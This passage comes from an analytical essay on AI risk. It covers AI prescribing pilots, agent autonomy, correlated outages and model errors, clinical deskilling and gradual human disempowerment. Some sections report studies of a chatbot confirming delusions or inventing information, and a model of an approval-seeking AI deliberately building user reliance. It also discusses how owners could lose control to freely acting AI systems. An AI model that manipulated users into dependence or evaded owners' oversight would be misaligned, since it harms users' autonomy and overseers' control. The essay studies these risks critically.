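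A hundred patients is also a small number. If none of them is seriously harmed, we can be 95 percent confident only that the rate of serious harm is below about 3 percent. Five hundred patients without serious harm would lower that limit to 0.6 percent, which could still mean up to 600 people harmed if 100,000 used the service. The physician John Whyte made the same objection to Doctronic in Fortune, arguing that a small error rate can cause real harm when many people use a service. Acne creams are a sensible place to start because their worst effects are usually mild.

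An average can hide a group of patients for whom the AI does badly. Utah changed Doctronic's agreement in a way that makes a similar problem easier to detect, perhaps for that reason. The company originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before it could move to the next phase, and now needs 250 in each group of medicines. For an AI that works from photographs, it would be an obvious step to check results separately by skin tone.

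Stage 3 requires different evidence. A 10 percent sample has only a 10 percent chance of including any one bad prescription, but if the same fault occurs 20 times, the sample has about an 88 percent chance of catching it at least once. Sampling is therefore much better at finding repeated faults than rare ones. Before relying on sampling, the state should know how patients fared weeks later, since a physician rereading the file would not see a reaction that the patient never reported.

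Nolla must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. These triggers suit a sudden failure better than a slow decline. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the office asks applicants to plan for moving back a phase if performance worsens, but its FAQ gives a level of agreement only for moving forward. A fall below 95 percent agreement would be a natural choice for moving back. Returning to full review from a 10 percent sample would also require ten times as many reviews, which is possible only if Nolla can still find the physicians.

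Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes an April 2026 letter in which Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot continued, but in May physicians were still authorising every renewal. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology in an interview about Nolla that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that the AI may count as a medical device that needs federal review.

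### How much freedom companies give their agents

Most companies with working agents seem to have kept people closely involved, at least until recently. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 60 deployed agents for which they had figures, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

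This is the best evidence against the idea that companies hand over control as soon as they can. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents probably came disproportionately from their own professional networks and that the field was changing quickly. A count of steps also doesn't measure how carefully people check the work when the agent stops, so the survey could include both attentive reviewers and people who click "approve" without reading.

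Whether the limits last depends on why companies set them. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes them to the models' lack of reliability. If that is right, companies would probably loosen them as models improve. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes ten steps without an error in about 90 percent of runs, but 100 steps in only about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, it completes 100 steps without an error in about 90 percent of runs. A company that tolerates one failed run in ten could then let the agent run for ten times as many steps.

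Pan and colleagues expect human involvement to outlast the current problems, because teams treat it as part of the design and people supply knowledge of the field that agents lack. Liability may also help keep people involved. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla (2026) bars the company from disclaiming responsibility for medical harm, which gives it a reason to keep checking. On balance, though, the limits that exist only because agents make mistakes will probably loosen as mistakes become rarer. Data from Claude Code suggest that users loosen them with experience even when the model stays the same.

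The tendency to leave settings alone can also work in people's favour. White cites a study in which 86 percent of new employees joined a pension plan when enrolment was automatic and 50 percent when it wasn't. Claude Code's cautious default also appears to hold for many people, since even its most experienced users keep some form of manual approval in more than half of their sessions. Unless the state extends it, Nolla's permission to prescribe expires after 12 months and the old rules return.

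## How hidden dependencies make separate systems fail together

When Nolla's permission expires, Utah can return to the old rules only if enough physicians are free to apply them. An organisation that adopts AI may assume it could go back to its previous method, but it can lose that ability without anyone noticing.

A hospital might buy an AI tool to summarise patient records. Doctors use it because it saves them an hour a day, and in the first year they could give it up with little trouble. Then the billing department starts copying the summaries into its invoices, and the pharmacy uses them to check for dangerous combinations of drugs. Neither tells the people who bought the tool. The clerks who wrote summaries by hand retire, and the hospital doesn't replace them. Five years later, the hospital's list of critical systems still describes the tool as optional, which was accurate when the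 list was written but no longer is.

Turning the tool off for a day would have exposed the dependency, but doing that while the tool is working costs money and annoys people. The dependency is harder to notice when the tool is reliable, because a hospital whose tool broke every month would keep its paper forms and the people who could fill them in.

Some dependencies lie outside the organisation. A bank might buy fraud detection from one company and customer service from another to avoid relying on a single supplier. If both companies rent the same AI model, the bank still depends on that one model for both services.

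### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the design of some systems makes serious accidents almost inevitable, however competent the operators are. These systems have *complex interactions*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They also have *tight coupling*, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that people have little chance to intervene. A nuclear power plant has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can be held a week later.

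Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

Other researchers, including the political scientist Todd La Porte, replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are also complex and tightly coupled, yet seldom have serious accidents. They attributed this to constant training and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. Perrow's two properties therefore seem to make accidents more likely, but not certain. AI agents can make systems more complex and more tightly coupled, because they connect systems that used to be separate and remove delays in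 which a person might have spotted a mistake.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose ten services, such as payments, deliveries and hospital records, each fail independently on 1 percent of days. The probability that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The average wait for such a day would be about 20 million times the age of the universe.

Now suppose that all ten rely on one provider that fails on 0.1 percent of days. All ten then fail together on at least 1 day in 1,000, or about once every three years. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several systems fail together because they share a component or a flaw.

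The provider is tempting because it is ten times as reliable as each service was alone. If only its failures remained, the ten services together would go from an average of one failure every ten days to one every hundred. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that when losses simply add up, the expected total is the sum of the individual expected losses, whether or not the failures have a common cause. But a common cause changes how often severe losses coincide, which matters most when services can replace one another. If one of ten supermarkets closes, its customers can go to another, but if all ten close, they have nowhere to go.

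Common causes also make backups less useful. If a main system and its backup are each down 1 percent of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.01 percent of the time, and a second backup cuts that to 0.0001 percent. Reliability engineers often assume that some share of failures affects every copy at once. If that share is 10 percent, the main system and one backup are both down about 0.108 percent of the time, and a second backup lowers this only to 0.100 percent.

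Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common causes from *propagation*, in which the failure of one service brings down others that depend on it. The two can happen together, and knowing that several services failed on the same day is not enough to tell whether a common cause or propagation was responsible.

### CrowdStrike and Amazon

Two recent outages that did not involve AI models show how each process works. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. The update made the software read memory it should not have, and because the software runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many computers were crashing every time they restarted, and technicians had to repair them one by one.

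Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, fewer than 1 percent of all Windows machines. But many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters, so the disruption was far out of proportion to their number. These organisations had different owners and did different work, but they had all bought CrowdStrike's security software. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. After six days, CrowdStrike reported that about 97 percent of its Windows installations were running again.

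Amazon's cloud outage of 20 October 2025 spread mainly from one system to others that depended on it. According to Amazon, two automated processes that maintain the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia interfered with each other and left it with no address, so other programs couldn't find it. Engineers restored the address in under three hours. But the system that starts new virtual servers depended on the database and had built up a backlog it couldn't clear. Amazon had no established procedure for this situation, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and several British banks, many of whose customers had probably never heard of the data centres in Virginia.

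### The outages of November 2026

A string of failures in November 2026 looked to many people like a single event. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected explanations from companies and officials.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft email and workplace tools | A failure during a server upgrade, traced to a hidden defect in a network fix |
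| 13 November | The US Federal Aviation Administration's network, which stopped departures nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction in the network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency |

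The US government and the companies said they had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage.

A cluster of failures is weak evidence of a common cause. If major outages happened at random about once a week, roughly one year in six would include a week with five or more. Journalists and the public also notice more outages after the first few because they are looking harder for them.

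AI was indirectly connected to at least one of them. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and many organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, did not restart properly after being patched. When AI finds a flaw in widely used software, thousands of organisations may have to change their systems in the same few days. Those systems could then fail at the same time, even if every patch is worth installing.

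An attacker can also exploit a component that other systems trust. Someone who hijacks a company's internal AI tool, for example, gains all the access the company has given that tool, so a tool that connects many systems can expose all of them at once.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Organisations that use the same AI model may share its errors of judgement, which can be harder to notice than an outage because the service keeps running. Researchers call this widespread reliance on one algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop and can lose it to one disease. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to different systems that share components, such as training data, and worried that these systems might repeatedly fail the same people.

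Monoculture can do harm even if nothing goes wrong with the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked remaining candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, both firms can have good reason to use the algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if neither did.

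In a small example of this effect, two firms take turns hiring one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0. Each firm's own ranking is correct half the time and the algorithm's is correct 53 percent of the time; otherwise, the rankings are random. The two hires are worth 2.542 in total on average if both firms use their own rankings, but 2.530 if both use the algorithm. The total is lower because the firm that chooses second must take the runner-up from a list that may be wrong, whereas its own ranking would have judged the remaining candidates independently. Even so, each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does.

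The loss in this example is only half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm is correct more than about 54 percent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies how large the loss can get in a related model and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad".

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates end up without one, however many algorithms employers use. They accept that several independent algorithms can gather more information than one, although a single system that combined them all could do at least as well. Their argument about exclusion does not apply to outages, because it relies on each lost job going to another candidate, and nobody gains a working payment system when ten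 of them fail.

Using different models makes simultaneous failure less likely only if their errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies.

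Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the best quarter of job applicants to interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent.

Some of this agreement may come from differences in question difficulty rather than hidden dependencies. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 90 percent of easy questions and 50 percent of hard ones correctly, on a test with equal numbers of both. Each model scores 70 percent, so a calculation that ignores difficulty predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 58 percent of questions. The true figure is 66 percent, because both do better on the easy questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the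 apparent excess agreement in two large datasets, and sometimes reversed it.

However, they could not conclude that the models were independent, because researchers estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions that expose it look hard. Either way, someone who relies on the models will find that they fail on the same questions. But the remedy depends on the explanation, because switching to a different kind of model could fix a blind spot but would help much less with questions that are hard for every model.

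Studies of forecasting suggest that copies of one model add very little to each other. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents that ran on the same model. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *ρ* (rho) is the correlation. Ten agents at 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand would be worth less than 1.5. A company that has ten copies of a model check one another's work is therefore getting little more than one opinion.

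*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasts. This measure probably overstates how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who knew nothing and gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would make the same error on each forecast.

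There is also evidence that leading models can make different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while eight weaker models in the same test had an average correlation of 0.90. Kim and colleagues' data showed the opposite pattern, so whether more accurate models share more errors seems to depend on the task. An organisation that wants two models to check each other should measure how often they fail together on its own work, rather than assume that different brands fail independently.

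### When people lose the skill

If an AI system fails, people may have to do its work. The hospital's clerks had retired, but even people who stay in their jobs may get worse at tasks they leave to AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The clinics then turned the AI on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

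Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, the rate was 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI, it was 25.3 percent, so the clinics did not clearly improve on their earlier results even when they used the system.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could explain the fall. He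 also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits.

The gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The two patient groups also differed in sex and sedation. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several such differences and still found a decline, but in a later reply to letters they described their work as a way to generate hypotheses.

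*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, a different measure from the Polish study's.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
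|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, because the doctors were still using AI on other days. That would ease worries about permanent loss of skill more than worries about sudden outages, which happen while people are still used to having the AI.

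There is little evidence either way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill after exposure to AI only in the Polish study. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had completed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the trial cannot show what happens to doctors who learn with AI from their first day and may never acquire the unaided skill.

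In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool does one part of the job reliably, doctors may sensibly shift their attention to other parts. They say this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

### What would stop a recovery

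None of the outages described here came close to an existential catastrophe. Amazon recovered in less than a day, and most of CrowdStrike's customers recovered within a week. A sceptic can reasonably ask why failures that engineers fix so quickly belong in a discussion of humanity's future.

Those repairs depended on conditions that might not hold in a worse failure. CrowdStrike knew which file was at fault, technicians could reach the computers, and the electricity and telephones still worked. More than 99 percent of Windows machines had not crashed, so there was plenty of working equipment. Most customers could also wait for service to return. In the supermarket scenario, where the shops would be empty within three days, a failure as short as Amazon's would do little harm, but one that took six days to repair could leave people hungry.

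AI could weaken these conditions if the people who make repairs come to rely on it too. Suppose AI agents write a power company's software and diagnose its faults, and the company's engineers no longer understand the code. If the agents and the software run on the same model, a fault in the model could disable both the service and the agents needed to repair it. Outside help would be harder to find if companies in other countries used the same model.

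Even a failure of this kind could be a terrible disaster without being existential. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail among people living in very different places and circumstances. A slow recovery also doesn't show that the damage is permanent, since a country could take ten years to rebuild its power grid and still succeed.

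Repeated failures might do lasting damage if society did not fully recover between them, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative account. If each crisis reduced a society's remaining capacity by 1 percent, 50 crises would reduce the total by about 40 percent. But if people repaired all the damage each time, the losses would not accumulate. The recent outages are closer to this second case, since the affected services came back.

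An organisation that recovers quickly from an AI failure can still become more dependent on AI. If the system is working again within a day, the organisation has little reason to pay for people who could do the work without AI, and after several such recoveries it may no longer employ any.

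## How growing reliance on AI could end human influence for good

An organisation that can run without people has less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues base their account of gradual disempowerment on this idea, which would apply even if engineers repaired every outage.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

People influence institutions partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The rest of their influence exists because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

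If a port relies on 500 dockers to load its ships, a strike closes the port, so its owner has to negotiate. Once machines load every ship, the dockers still have the legal right to strike, but they have no work to withdraw. But if the machines still needed 20 people, those 20 could close the port by themselves. Partial automation can therefore leave some workers with more bargaining power than before, so the argument that reliance on AI could end human influence is strongest if AI replaces people almost completely.

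Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to outcompete people in almost every role. Institutions would still seek profit, growth or security, but they could achieve these without keeping people healthy, educated or content. In the worst case, people would have too little influence to secure even what they need to stay alive.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), accepts the argument and calls this the "Phase 2" problem. In Phase 1, developers have to make AI do what its users want and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, people have to keep control of the future while AI outperforms them at nearly everything. Mowshowitz knows of no good plan for Phase 2. He also warns that "gradual" need not mean slow. Benjamin Todd, in an online thread summarising the argument, suggested that the process could take five to ten years, and Mowshowitz thinks the point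 of no return could easily come sooner.

### The economy, culture and the state

Most people get their income from wages, and companies decide what to produce based on what people buy. If AI takes over the work, people will lose those wages. If it also takes over management, companies will no longer have staff who might object to a harmful decision.

AI could produce most of what people read and watch, and provide much of their companionship. Until now, ideas that ruined their believers tended to die out, because a group needed living, productive members to pass its ideas on. AI could keep such ideas, like the belief that humanity should make way for machines, in circulation without those members.

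The state's incentives change with its sources of money. If a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages, neglecting schools and hospitals so badly that wages fall by a quarter costs it 20 percent of its revenue. If those taxes supply only 4 percent, the same neglect costs it 1 percent. Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter so much and worries more that people will lose the power to rebel. Even dictators have had to avoid provoking a revolt and keep people alive to work and fight, and he expects AI to remove that check.

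Countries that live on oil income depend less on their citizens' work, so they partly show how governments treat people they need less. Many are undemocratic, but Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, saves much of the income for its citizens. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. Institutions can evidently serve people they don't need, at least while those people vote and other citizens still have bargaining power. Nobody knows whether they would continue to do so if hardly anyone had bargaining power.

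### How one loss speeds up another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of human influence over the economy, culture or government weakens the defences in the other two, so law and custom may not be enough to protect people's economic position. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying. Governments can use AI to influence culture, which makes it harder for citizens to organise.

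Whether people lose all their influence depends on how strongly losses in one area cause losses in the others. Suppose AI directly removes 10 percent of people's influence in each of the three areas, and every point lost in one area causes a loss of 0.3 points in each of the other two. The first 10 points then lead to 6 more in every area, those 6 lead to 3.6, and the total loss in each area levels off at 25 points. If each point lost causes a loss of 0.45 points instead of 0.3, the total reaches 100 and people lose all their influence.

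Now suppose people also resist, and win back half a point for every point they lose. Even with the stronger links, the total loss is then only about 17 points. Jedlička complains that the slow scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In this example, that would mean setting the resistance to zero. Nobody has measured the links or the resistance, so the argument shows only that a spiral is possible, not that it is likely.

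### Kasirzadeh's accumulative model

In Kasirzadeh's model, institutions fail people by breaking down. Her scenario, set in 2040, is called "the perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its harms.

| Harm | What happens by 2040 | How it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person | One successful deception makes the next easier |
| Insecurity | Criminals hijack household devices, small laboratories design pathogens, and fakes pass for real documents | Attacks grow from identity theft to assaults on power grids |
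| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Governments watch their citizens | Citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 | Wealth concentrates, and automated trading amplifies market swings |
| Rights infringement | Constant monitoring leads people to censor themselves | Public debate and democratic participation weaken |

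These harms turn into a catastrophe when society can no longer absorb a shock, which in the scenario is the cyberattack on power grids. Already unstable markets collapse, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. In a healthier society, the same attack might have caused only a terrible but temporary blackout.

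Kasirzadeh leaves the threshold's value for later work, but suggests that expert judgement, past trends and regular monitoring could help to set it. It may not be a single number, because a society that could survive a week without electricity might not survive a month. Without some estimate, the model is hard to test, because people who survive a crisis may just not have reached the threshold yet.

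She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage. The comparison supports her main point about definitions, which is that it would be a mistake to count only single decisive events as catastrophes, because a catastrophe can build up from many small causes.

It does not show that harms from AI add up in the same way. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, a tonne from one country has the same effect as a tonne from another, and scientists can measure the total. The harms from a deepfake and a lost job can't be measured in a common unit, and people can repair some of the damage. Her other comparison, the build-up of nuclear weapons, shows that a build-up can be partly reversed, because the world has far fewer warheads now than in the 1980s.

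Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now much more closely connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a local crisis that spread worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that crises can spread this way, but it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

### Distorted conversations with a chatbot

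Researchers have begun to measure how AI affects people's control over their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. Because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, the study mainly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user in this way. An AI model rated that potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that the user had been disempowered, such as regret about a message that Claude had drafted.

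| Type of distortion | What counts as severe | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

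These rates are low, but on a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Personal topics carried more risk. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

The rates are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe". The study could also easily have missed actual harm, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

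Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Signs of actual harm also rose that summer, then fell towards the end of the period. The cause is unknown. New Claude models came out around the time of the increase, but different people may have started rating conversations, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

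Even a clear rise would not show that society was losing control. The definition leaves out most loss of skill, and someone could hold accurate beliefs and live by their own values while having no job and no say in government. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without distorted conversations, but they suggest one way the two could be connected. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the AI also distorts what its users express, important work could drift away from human values.

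Individual distortions would also have to push people in the same direction to change a society. If chatbots misled 1 percent of voters, half towards each of two parties, the effects would cancel out. If they moved all of them from one party to the other, the gap between the parties would change by 2 percentage points. A one-sided shift is more plausible when millions of people use the same model, but voters could still reverse the result at the next election, as long as elections still decided who governed.

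### How advice can turn into control

Reliance might also grow because an AI system benefits from it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person who consults an AI that can only talk. For example, someone asks for driving directions, finds that they are usually right, stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way alone.

In the model, *ε* (epsilon) is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message, it becomes

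(1 − *δ*) × *ε* + *η* × (1 − *ε*),

where *η* (eta) is how strongly the message builds reliance and *δ* (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. If *η* is 0.01 and nothing fades, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 14 percent of the time after 15 messages and 63 percent of the time after 100.

Suppose the AI's reward is the user's approval, and people who rely on it approve more. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it gets 0.1 less approval now. The first such message also raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 approval in every later round. If the AI values each round 5 percent less than the one before, it needs 15 later rounds to make up the loss, so building reliance increases its total reward only in sessions of at least 16 rounds.

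Oberman's index of lost control compares a person's current position with what they could have achieved without the AI. It adds the loss from being steered into a worse position to the drop in what the person can now guarantee for themselves, then subtracts a credit for any real help the AI gives. A fixed cap on influence limits that drop, and wiping the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither reverses the loss from past steering.

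There is some evidence for the incentive in the model. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. But a program like those developers use to score answers during training neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers overall.

Oberman presents the result as applying to a single relationship, not a whole society. The model also leaves out the possibility that the person's wants change, or that the person uses advice to form their own plan. A cap may be less secure across a society than in the model, because the officials who enforce it would use AI too.

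### Whether property and votes would protect people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their wages and still control the economy. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them and give people the money. People would also remain the main audience for culture, so their tastes would still shape it. The essay accepts that power could become extremely concentrated, but argues that there is little reason to think all humans would lose it.

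Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights depend on a state willing to enforce them, so people would become more dependent on the state as it came to need them less. Money collected in someone's name also doesn't always give that person power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides what it collects. Kulveit added that culture forms people's tastes, so whoever produces most of it can change what audiences want.

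Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II was overthrown. That history looks more like a takeover than a gradual decline, although it also shows that a title can remain long after the power is gone.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that AI systems would collude against people and expected them to keep one another in check. Mowshowitz answers that the argument doesn't depend on collusion. Owners who let their AI systems act freely would outcompete those who insisted on approving each decision, so owners would gradually lose control of what they own. Competition among the AI systems would add to this pressure rather than protect anyone.

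Votes could lose their influence in a similar way. Officials who carry out a government's decisions can refuse an illegal order or resign. If AI systems do that work, someone has to decide whom they obey. Kulveit argues that systems loyal to the state as an institution would leave politicians approving decisions they didn't really make, while systems loyal to a president would create a personal dictatorship. He expects citizens and the state to resist the dictatorship, which suggests that people would not always give up control quietly.

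### Whether aligned AI could warn people

If developers solve alignment, leaders could ask AI systems where their policies would lead and get a truthful answer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents this as a major reason to doubt that growing reliance on AI would permanently end human influence. People could also have millions of AI systems research the remaining problems. The essay adds that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be good for people, since humans are often selfish or incompetent, and that refusing to do so could be a serious mistake.

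But the essay contains the best reply to its own objection. Companies might sell AI that flatters customers because customers prefer it, and governments might want AI that justifies their existing plans. People could then dismiss an accurate warning as a political attack. The approval ratings for distorted conversations make this somewhat more plausible, though a user who enjoys flattery about a relationship may still want the truth about a threat to their life.

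Mowshowitz thinks asking an aligned AI for a solution is a reasonable fallback but not a first choice, because people may already have taken steps they can't reverse. In a discussion of his essay, one commenter argued that the problem would largely disappear if everyone had an AI that represented them faithfully and accepted correction, but thought *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people would lose influence even then. The disagreement seems to be partly about whether faithful representatives could protect people who had nothing left to bargain with.

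### Whether the past is a guide

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that automation has usually made people richer in the long run, but they argue that new technology served people because economies still needed them. Machines replaced weavers and farm workers, but employers needed people for other jobs, including many the machines had created. If AI could do those jobs too, the historical record would be much weaker evidence about its effects. The record is still good evidence about AI that replaces only some kinds of work, so its relevance depends largely on whether any important work remains that only people can do.

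### Whether people would notice and coordinate

A slow process gives people time to learn, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that most work on the problem can wait until it is clearer. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI. None of their leaders would want to lose power, and an agreement among them would be easier to keep because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly.

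Jedlička expects people to act even earlier, because they respond to what they believe AI will do, much as a false rumour can make depositors empty a healthy bank. He calls a social upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI a *social singularity*. His argument is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which people stay passive for decades, but conflict would not necessarily slow AI down. In his example, the success of the atomic bomb persuaded governments to spend more on military science.

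Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic about agreements. If countries can't agree to pause AI development, he argues, limiting AI's use will be even harder, because they would have to restrain every firm and government that could gain from it. Kulveit also rejects the idea that a few dozen people are in charge, since the leaders of large organisations often serve the organisation more than they direct it.

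### The weakest step

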